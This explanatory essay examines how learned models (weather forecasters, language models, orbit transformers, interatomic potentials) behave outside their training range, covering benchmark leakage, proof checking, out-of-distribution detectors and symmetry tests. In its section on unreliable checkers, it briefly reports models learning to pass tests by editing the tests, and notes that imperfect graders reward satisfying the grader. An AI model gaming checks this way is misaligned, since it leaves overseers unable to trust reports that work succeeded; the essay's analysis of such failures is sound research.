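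Sun and colleagues' versions of FourCastNet show the same thing in practice. The version that couldn't forecast a Category 5 storm scored about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) similarly reports that Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physical models overall, but did worse on the few that turned suddenly.

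A random split into training and test data doesn't directly test for unprecedented storms either, as *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) points out.

### Why even a perfect average underestimates records

Several groups replied in 2026 that Zhang and colleagues had not shown a failure to extrapolate. Learned models that give a single forecast are usually trained to minimize squared error, which is smallest when the forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast of this average underestimates days selected because they turned out extreme.

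Suppose a day's temperature differs from normal by the sum of a predictable part, with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and an unpredictable part, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Both are normally distributed and independent. The best average forecast is the predictable part. On days that turn out to be *y* degrees above normal, this forecast averages

*y* × 3²/(3² + 1²) = 0.9*y*.

This forecast is 1 °C too low on days 10 °C above normal and 1.5 °C too low on days 15 °C above normal. The error grows linearly, as it did for the learned models, although this forecast has no training range.

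The example doesn't explain why HRES did better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, so its forecast isn't smoothed towards an average. But if that forecast were a random draw from the possible outcomes, HRES's forecasts for those days would also average 0.9*y*, and the randomness would make its typical error larger. HRES must have had some other advantage. It may have contained more information about the records, predicted extremes too often, or shared errors with the data that Zhang and colleagues used to judge it.

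The temperature results provide evidence for the last of these. Zhang and colleagues mostly judged the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0, the starting states of HRES's own forecasts. This is common practice, and they also compared HRES with the operational learned models using HRES-fc0 for both. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 using each reference in turn. On heat and cold records selected from ERA5, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when judged against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when judged against HRES-fc0. For wind records, HRES did best with either reference, so Zhang and colleagues' wind result is more secure.

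Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, used the same statistical method to convert each model's single forecasts into probabilities. GraphCast and FuXi then beat HRES in most comparisons, including those with thresholds at historical records. This shows that the forecasts contained useful information about extremes. But the method fitted the probabilities to the same weather used to score them, so a forecaster at the time could not have made the same conversion.

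### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts for the same day, which gives a probability for each outcome. This allows a fairer comparison with ECMWF's physical ensemble. Wessel and colleagues compared it with two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on the heat records of 2022. They also included a statistically corrected version of the physical ensemble, since weather services rarely use the raw output. The correction replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution whose mean and variance are

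μ = *a* + *bm* + a seasonal term, and σ² = γ + δ*s*²,

where *m* and *s*² are the ensemble's own mean and variance. They fitted the other constants separately for each place to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The table shows the results against HRES-fc0. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, counted as 1 if the record fell and 0 if it didn't.

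| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| Physical, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

Both learned ensembles did better than the raw physical ensemble and gave more reliable probabilities. The simple correction removed most of the physical ensemble's misses, but the corrected ensemble forecast records too often. Much of the raw ensemble's error therefore came from a bias that a fitted formula could reduce, even on days hotter than any in the two years of data used to fit it.

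The choice of reference mattered here too. ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and HRES-fc0 about 796,000, but only about 317,000 were in both. Against ERA5, the physical ensemble sometimes had the better Brier score. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles still did better, but by a smaller margin. For the learned ensembles, 50 to 52 percent of station records were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physical ensemble.

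Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, using thresholds from the old record up to two standard deviations of local variability beyond it. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the learned models' advantage over the physical ensemble grew from 18–34 percent at the record to 55–62 percent at the highest threshold. This growth does not necessarily mean that the learned models extrapolate well, because the score also counts occasions without a record and penalises any probability the forecast gave to one. At the record threshold, about 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from occasions when no record fell. The physical ensemble had forecast the most extreme heat about eight times as often as it happened.

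On the 28 occasions when such heat did occur, WeatherNext 2's error was 18 percent larger than the physical ensemble's. This comparison has the opposite bias, because it includes only cases of extreme heat and so favors a model that forecasts extremes too often. With so few cases, neither figure is enough to show which model would give better warning of exceptional heat.

The evidence for cold is stronger. In the 203 most extreme cases, WeatherNext 2's error was about half that of the physical ensemble. Results for wind were mixed. One learned model did better at every threshold, two lost their advantage on the most extreme records in longer forecasts, and a small version of GenCast did worse throughout.

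### Cyclones in recent seasons

Learned models now predict cyclone tracks very well. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model had the most accurate tracks of any public forecast by September 2026, ahead of the US National Hurricane Center's. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model correctly forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. But these successes are weak evidence that learned models can extrapolate, because a cyclone's path depends mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

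Learned weather models have more trouble forecasting a storm's strength than its position. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. FGN gave a higher probability to the observed positions than the physical ensemble did for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could score. But both learned models underestimated the strongest winds for much of the forecast, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10 percent of the reference.

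This error may come from the training data. ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds, and further training on HRES-fc0 did not fully remove this bias. A model that matched ERA5 perfectly would still underestimate the winds, even for storms well within its fitted range.

### Combining the two kinds of model

Some forecasters combine learned and physical models to use the strengths of each. In a study of the July 2023 floods in northern China, researchers took the large-scale flow at the region's borders from Pangu-Weather, a learned model, instead of a global physical model. A detailed physical model of the region then calculated the extreme rain. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, this extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days.

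By late 2026, learned ensembles had the better overall scores for local heat and cold records. These tests don't show how the ensembles would handle an event stronger than any in their training data, anywhere in the world, and Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out failure on such events. A more direct test would be to train one of the new ensembles without the strongest events, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet.

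Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data. A physical model can generate storms stronger than any on record, and training on them would extend the learned model's fitted range. The learned model would also inherit the simulation's errors, as the transistor networks trained on BSIM-CMG inherited that model's errors.

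## Language models, whose training range is unknown

Researchers can list the years of weather data FourCastNet was trained on, just as an engineer can list the voltages measured for a transistor model. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and most developers don't publish the text they train it on. People therefore test and use these models without knowing whether a question lies inside the fitted range.

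### Why nobody can look it up

Outsiders can't search training text that a company keeps private. The company's own staff can, but there is far too much to read, and a search may miss a question that appears in another language, in different words, or halfway through a forum discussion about something else. The text may also include answers written by an earlier model that had seen the question.

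Even a complete list of the training texts would not be enough to determine whether a question falls outside the training range. A voltage of 1.2 V is clearly outside a range that ends at 1.0 V, but a question has no such coordinate. Suppose the training text proves that the square root of 2 is irrational, and someone asks for a proof about the square root of 3, which applies the same method to a new number. Researchers who define the fitted range geometrically must first decide how to measure the distance between these two texts.

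### How leaked questions raise a score

If a test question and its answer have leaked into the training text, the question is no longer held out, and the model's answer shows only how well it fits a training example. Suppose a share *c* of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, but solves only a share *p* of the others. Its score is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*.

If a model solves 65 percent of new problems but has seen 20 percent of the test problems and gets all of those right, it will score 72 percent. It would rank above a better model that solves 70 percent of new problems and has seen none of the test.

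SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to write a fix, and automatic tests decide whether it works. The projects' own fixes were already public. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and in February 2026 recommended abandoning it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives as one reason that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. According to Tessl's *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*, OpenAI explained that developers find such leaks hard to avoid because people use and discuss the code so widely.

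The other reason was faulty tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6 percent of the benchmark. At least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16 percent), had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every solution except the project's own, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84 percent. A model that remembered the project's own fixes could score higher, so differences between scores near the top of the scale would have reflected memory more than skill.

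OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has 1,865 longer tasks. Some come from private code, which makes leaks less likely but doesn't ensure that the tests are correct. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

### A model trained only on orbits

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown data by training a model themselves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with the orbits of planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described these orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the planet and its star,

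*F* = *G* × *m* × *M* / *r*²,

where *m* and *M* are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. For a single planet, both descriptions predict the same positions, but Newton's also applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicted orbits well had learned anything like Newton's law.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next position. On new solar systems its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. However, planets move so little between observations that guessing each one stays where it is would explain about 99.8 percent of the variation within an orbit. The longer forecasts are better evidence of the network's accuracy, because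 a hundred steps ahead its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from that simple guess.

Next, they fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, to predict the force on a planet instead of its position. For our own solar system they supplied 1 percent of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the forces it predicted. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. One of them was

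*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*)),

which doesn't depend on the distance at all. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple prediction method the true masses and positions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

That comparison is not quite fair, because the network wasn't given the masses. A planet's mass barely affects its simulated orbit, but the force on the planet is proportional to its mass. Because the masses varied by a factor of up to 10,000, no network could work out the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the effect of distance to predict. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the masses didn't matter. The network's failure to learn how force depends on distance is therefore the more important result.

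Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula using the test points most similar to the fine-tuning data, so unfamiliar orbits don't explain the failure either. The inputs were within the fitted range, and only the task was new.

Networks trained on the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. Their top predicted moves were legal more than 99 percent of the time, but after fine-tuning to reconstruct the board, they often predicted a wrong board with the same legal moves. Predicting the next move had required only information about which moves were legal.

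### Two replies about the orbits

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) blamed the way the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting values, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. It learned their order only partly during training, and without accurate positions a network can't calculate distances.

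Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions the networks took as input. They then tried to read the shape of the ellipse and the force from the networks' internal signals with a linear formula. The table shows the *R*² of these readings.

| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
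| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Newton's law explains why two positions can be enough. If **r** is the planet's position relative to its star and Δ*t* is a short time step, then

next **r** ≈ 2 × current **r** − previous **r** − *GM* × **r**/*r*³ × Δ*t*².

The last term is the effect of the force. Calculating it requires *GM*, which depends on the mass of the star. This was easy in Liu and colleagues' data because *GM* was the same for every orbit. In Vafa and colleagues' original data, the stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the mass of the Sun. A star's mass can't be calculated from two positions, so limiting the network to two positions probably wouldn't have worked on that data.

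The networks that saw 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately than those that saw two. A developer choosing by error on held-out orbits would have picked a network that represented ellipses better than forces.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the fine-tuning had destroyed what the network knew. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear formula to its internal signals. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, this formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear formula applied directly to the positions reached 0.45, so the network had added useful information. Internò and colleagues pointed out that the fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, which gave the network no reason to preserve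 more general knowledge.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original networks had learned little, and the linear formula had a typical error of 140 percent. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18 percent, probably because the networks learned the answer during the test.

These replies weaken the claim that the orbit network encoded nothing about forces, but they don't show that it had learned Newton's law. The linear formula's typical error was still about 25 percent, and the law that Internò and colleagues extracted from the network had an extra term besides 1/*r*². A signal may also correlate with the force without affecting the network's predictions, an objection Vafa and colleagues had already made to this kind of test. Information that ordinary fine-tuning erases is also of little use to someone who wants to fine-tune a model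 for a new task.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the result is little evidence about current ones.

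### Changing familiar problems

Testers can't choose a commercial model's training data, but they can take a problem that is almost certainly in it and change one of the conditions. A model that has only memorized the original will give the wrong answer. In 2023 and 2024, researchers who changed the numbers or rules of well-known problems often found that language models did worse. Those models are now obsolete, and the best current ones handle much harder changes.

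*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five current AI systems on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. Experts often created a problem by changing one from their own recent papers. One problem concerns black holes in four-dimensional spacetime, whereas the published calculation used five dimensions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem.

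Opus made a similar mistake in another case, using the starting values from a related paper instead of the ones in the question. It did this only when it could search the web, so the familiar version can mislead a model even when it comes from a search rather than the training data.

*PHYRD* (2026) applies the method more systematically. It has 63 problems in which a model must derive published results in theoretical physics and 43 that change the theory's conditions, with more planned from new papers. A lower score on the changed problems would suggest that a model relies on the published versions, though the changed problems may simply be harder.

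### Writing new problems

Chandra and colleagues asked their experts for problems whose answers were unpublished, easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert in the relevant field about a day or less without AI. Each system could write and run programs, and attempted each problem once with web search and once without. The table shows how many of the 50 problems each system solved.

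| System | With web search | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra cost about $2.33 per problem. The problem it missed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and none of the other systems solved it either. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions. Other physics tests have had similar trouble. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), which had experts re-grade the models' answers, found that some evaluations were broken and that leading benchmarks were close to saturation.

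Leaks are less likely here than with SWE-bench Verified, but Chandra and colleagues can't rule them out, because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems. Each system also had only one attempt per problem in each round, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance.

The systems did almost as well without web search, even on problems that need detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised much of that literature. One problem supports this, because a human couldn't understand its notation without reading a particular paper. In other cases, a system may have derived the formulas from scratch. So much of the background was probably within the fitted range, even though the answers were new.

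Some tests depend less on published knowledge. One is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. According to R&D World, every leading model scored below 1 percent when the test came out, but Astra later scored 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed no more moves than people did. Developers had time to train on similar games between the two results, so some of the improvement may have come from a wider fitted range.

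### What success on new problems shows

Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a slightly different case. Solving one may require only a new combination of familiar steps. Netanyahu and colleagues' method extrapolated in a similar way, by splitting an unfamiliar input into two familiar parts. A high score on such problems is good evidence that a model will do well on others of the same kind, but weaker evidence that it will do well on problems that need a new idea.

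Learned models can do more than repeat their data, contrary to what some critics claim. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so the training data can't have contained a proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) documents that the proof relies on published results. But human mathematicians also build on published results, and every step of a formal proof follows a known rule. If a model can combine enough familiar steps in the right order, it can reach results far from anything in its data.

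One proof can't show how reliable a model is on unfamiliar problems, though. That would require knowing how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Claude also worked with a mathematician on the proof, so it doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

### Why a proof checker makes the fitted range irrelevant

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It checks only the proof, so the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on whether the problem resembled anything in a model's training data.

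Suppose a model is working so far outside its fitted range that only one in 1,000 of its proofs is correct. If the proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, the fitted range affects how many attempts the model needs, but not whether an accepted proof is correct.

The checker has to be extremely reliable for this to work. If it accepted even 1 percent of wrong attempts, it would accept about ten wrong answers for every correct one.

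A valid proof can also prove the wrong statement. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. Rubinstein separately confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. People therefore had to judge only a short statement, and computers could check the 17 million lines.

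Checking a proof doesn't explain it. Anthropic staff and Claude soon produced a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks. But Rubinstein's 265-page explanation is a working draft, written with the help of three AI systems, and it still depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright.

Circuit simulators have a more limited check of this kind. A simulator can put its final voltages into the circuit's equations and see whether the currents balance, however strange its earlier guesses were. If they do, the voltages solve the equations, but the transistor model in those equations may still be wrong. An engineer has to measure a transistor to check the model.

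### When there is no reliable checker

Most answers from language models can't be checked as conclusively as a proof. The tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct programs, and Redwood Research's models learned to pass tests by editing the tests. In *TheoPhysEval*, the experts' answers contained mistakes. A weather forecast can be checked clearly, but only after people have had to act on it. Training with an imperfect grader can also reward a model as much for satisfying the grader as for doing the task.

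A model's judgement of research ideas is even harder to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The paper kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs. It estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the final choices 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time.

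Guessing would score 50 percent on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points for 92 pairs. The best model scored only about two standard deviations above that average, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely.

The test may underestimate both people and models. A commenter on *TASTE* at the online forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and apparently couldn't search the web. With more time, both people and models might have changed some of their judgements.

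Chandra and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in physics. When they asked AI systems to suggest new problems, the systems tended to focus on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues say this is only their experience and they can't quantify it.

Choosing good research matters for AI safety because, as Baig and colleagues explain, one strategy for making AI safer is to have AI systems do some of the safety research. But the labels in *TASTE* record what researchers prefer, which may not be the research that turns out best. Checking this directly would mean carrying out both proposals in each pair and comparing the results. That would be slow and expensive, and researchers might still disagree about which project was more useful.

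## Which fitting and testing practices carry over

Machine-learned interatomic potentials are the learned models most like compact models. Such a model predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom from their positions. A simulation then uses the forces to move the atoms in small steps. Researchers fit the model to quantum-mechanical calculations, which are accurate but too slow to repeat at every step. They can run a new calculation for almost any arrangement of atoms, much as a device engineer can take another measurement, so they have been able to try most of the device modellers' practices.

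### Declaring a range and warning outside it

A BSIM3 parameter set can state which transistor sizes it covers, and the simulator usually stops if a designer asks for another. Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, gave interatomic potentials a similar warning, called the extrapolation grade. Their potential is a sum of fixed functions with *m* fitted coefficients, so *m* well-chosen training arrangements are enough to determine it. The predicted energy of any new arrangement is then a weighted sum of the energies of those *m* arrangements:

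*E* = *C*₁*E*₁ + *C*₂*E*₂ + … + *C*ₘ*E*ₘ.

The grade is the largest absolute value among the weights *C*. If it is at most 1, the prediction counts as interpolation. A grade of 5 means an error in one of the training energies could become five times as large in the prediction. The weights depend only on the atoms' positions, so the program can calculate the grade without knowing the true energy.

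The same calculation would have given a warning about the Curtice model. Suppose an engineer fits its cubic polynomial to measurements at gate voltages between −1.4 and 0 V. The four best voltages to measure are the two ends and about −1.0 and −0.4 V. With measurements at those voltages, the grade is about 8 at −2.0 V and 51 at −3.0 V, so an error of 0.1 mA in a single measurement could shift the current at −3.0 V by 5 mA. The grade doesn't measure the error of the formula, though. Even with perfect measurements, the cubic would be wrong at −3.0 V, because a real transistor is off there.

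In simulations of lithium, the grade was a good guide to the size of the error. For 95 percent of the arrangements, the typical force error in electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å) was between 0.04 and 0.22 times the grade.

A neural network isn't a weighted sum of fixed functions, so it needs a different measure. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, used the numbers that a network calculates to describe each atom's surroundings. They sorted the training atoms into clusters by these numbers. For a new atom, the grade is

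γ = (distance from the centre of the nearest cluster) / (threshold for that cluster).

A difference counts less in directions where the cluster's training atoms vary widely. The threshold is near the upper end of the training atoms' distances, so only 2 to 5 percent of those atoms have a grade above 1.

Lysogorskiy and colleagues took a potential trained on one large dataset and tested it on another that included much stranger arrangements of atoms. The grade flagged 28.9 percent of the atoms. The average force error was 0.123 eV/Å for the other atoms and 8.4 eV/Å for the flagged ones, although some extreme arrangements account for much of the larger error. Calculating the grade slowed simulations by about 6 percent at most.

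A grade can still miss obvious cases if it uses the wrong features. One version ranked force errors slightly better than the chosen version, but it failed to flag stretched crystals of any of the six elements tested. As the atoms moved apart, their features shrank towards zero, a value well inside the range of the training data.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Other researchers have tried to recognise unfamiliar inputs to many kinds of network, which is often called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials. They left one group of materials, such as carbides or cubic crystals, out of the training data, then measured how often a detector ranked a material from that group as stranger than a familiar one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best detector averaged 0.531.

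This result is less alarming than it looks, because in 111 of the 264 tests the networks were no less accurate on the left-out group, so a detector that missed those materials did no harm. Detectors based on distance or density did better where the network's error rose more. The detectors also used the network's last internal layer, which Lysogorskiy and colleagues found to be a poor basis for their grade because it had discarded too much information about the atoms.

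Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why a classifier may lack the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, so the network's internal signals for the two overlapped, and a standard detector scored 0.537. Detectors that rely on the network's confidence have another weakness. A blurred cat can produce low confidence even though the training data included many cats, while a dog may get a confident wrong answer.

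Detectors have similar problems on medical data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that only generative methods, which model the inputs themselves, flagged unfamiliar recordings of brain activity, while the other methods flagged cases where the classifier was unsure. *CURE-OOD* (2026) compared how easily detectors picked up a change in medical data with how much the change harmed predictions of patients' survival. For one detector, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.05 across 16 combinations of task and change. Choosing a detector by its record elsewhere is also risky, since *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector depended on the subject of the images and the underlying model.

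A warning therefore carries over best to a model with a narrow subject, if its developers check the warning against real errors in that subject. This is much harder for language models. Besides being secret, their training data is so broad, according to *AP-OOD* (2026), that it is difficult to find texts outside it for testing a detector. Training also happens in several phases with different data, so it is unclear which phase's data should define the range.

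### Why nearly every new input is outside the convex hull

A rectangle of allowed sizes works for transistors because there are only two sizes to check. Suppose instead that a model has 1,000 independent inputs and 1,000 training examples. For any one input, a new example from the same source has a 2/1,001 chance of falling outside the training range. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 1,000 inputs is about 86 percent, so a program that rejected every example with an input outside its training range would reject most ordinary examples.

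Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, made a similar argument with a stricter boundary, the convex hull. This is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. For two inputs, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly

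2^(*d*/2) / *d*.

If points are drawn uniformly from a 100-dimensional ball, it takes about 11 trillion of them before a new point is likely to fall inside their convex hull. "Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" found that, in three collections of images, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell rapidly as more pixels were included. It concluded that successful networks nearly always extrapolate, and that being outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a prediction will be good.

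In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that a network may use far fewer dimensions than its inputs have. The last internal layer of some small image classifiers had 128 numbers, but a second network could compress these to four or eight without reducing the classifier's accuracy. After compression, most test images were inside the hull of the training data.

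That reply doesn't work for every model. In *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) found that once they used 10 to 20 dimensions, almost no test atoms were inside the hull, but the predictions were still accurate. Their potentials needed about that many dimensions to reach their best accuracy.

Both replies found that how close an input is to the training data, or how densely the data cover its neighbourhood, is a better guide than the hull. A hull can also contain large gaps. The centre of a ring of training points, for example, is inside the hull but may be far from all of them. The convex-hull argument is a good reason not to copy the device modellers' rectangles, but it doesn't show that all new inputs are equally risky. Wu and colleagues use a definition closer to ordinary usage, in which a model extrapolates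 when the test inputs come from a larger region than the training distribution covers.

### Building in limits and symmetries

Device modellers build some known facts into the formula, such as zero current at zero drain voltage. Designers of interatomic potentials do the same with rotation. Rotating a molecule must leave its energy unchanged and rotate the forces with it, and designers can build a network so that this holds whatever its weights are.

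Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, tested whether building symmetry into a network still helps when data are plentiful. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular arrangements. Error fell as a power of the computing used for training, and fell faster for networks with more built-in symmetry, so their relative advantage grew with more computing. Training an unconstrained network with a penalty for broken symmetry did not bring the same benefit. The tests used held-out data within the range of the training data, so they don't show better accuracy outside it.

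Networks can also learn a symmetry from examples. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a network whose symmetry error fell as its training set grew from one to four million examples, while its predictions improved by 40 to 60 percent. However, a physical law that a network follows only approximately can cause problems in a long simulation. Some networks predict forces directly instead of calculating them from the slope of an energy, which is faster but doesn't guarantee that energy is conserved. *The dark side of the forces* (2024) recommends using directly predicted forces only together with forces calculated from an energy.

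A developer can sometimes repair a finished model. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, describe networks that respect rotations but not mirror images, and so predict a small sideways stress in crystals where symmetry forbids it. Averaging the prediction with the one for the mirrored crystal removes the error, at twice the computing cost. The same method would work for a symmetrical transistor. If the drain is at +*x* and the source at −*x*, replacing the modelled current *I*(*x*) with

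[*I*(*x*) − *I*(−*x*)] / 2

makes it reverse exactly when the terminals are exchanged.

Building exact laws into a model carries over well where such laws are known, and it's better to put a law in the formula than to penalize violations during fitting. A built-in law doesn't replace data, though. Podryabinkin and Shapeev's potentials had the correct symmetries built in, but one fitted to solid lithium at 300 kelvin had a force error of 0.016 eV/Å in the solid and 12.1 eV/Å in the liquid at 900 kelvin. Most questions put to a language model have no comparable law to build in.

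### Checking behaviour by changing the input

The Gummel symmetry test exchanges a transistor's source and drain and checks that the current reverses. It needs no measurements, because the tester knows how the current must change without knowing its correct value. Programmers call this kind of check metamorphic testing.

Hänseroth and Dreßler applied 14 tests of required behaviour to 64 published interatomic potentials. One test rotates a cluster of atoms. Another represents a crystal as a block of several identical cells and checks that the energy grows in proportion to the number of cells. A third moves one atom slightly and records the change in force on a second atom, then moves the second and records the change in force on the first. The two changes must match if the forces come from a single energy. A fourth runs a simulation forwards, reverses every velocity and checks that the atoms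 return to where they started.

Each test gives a deviation *d* from the exact result, which becomes a score of

exp(−*d*/λ),

where λ sets how large a deviation matters. The correct result is exact, but choosing λ takes judgement. Potentials with similar published errors differed by two orders of magnitude in these tests. One potential's errors kept improving as its developers trained it further on new data, while its behaviour got worse until simulations using it failed.

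A small example by Podryabinkin and Shapeev shows how a better average can go with worse behaviour. The true energy of an imaginary particle is

*x*² + *x*³ exp(−*x*²/2),

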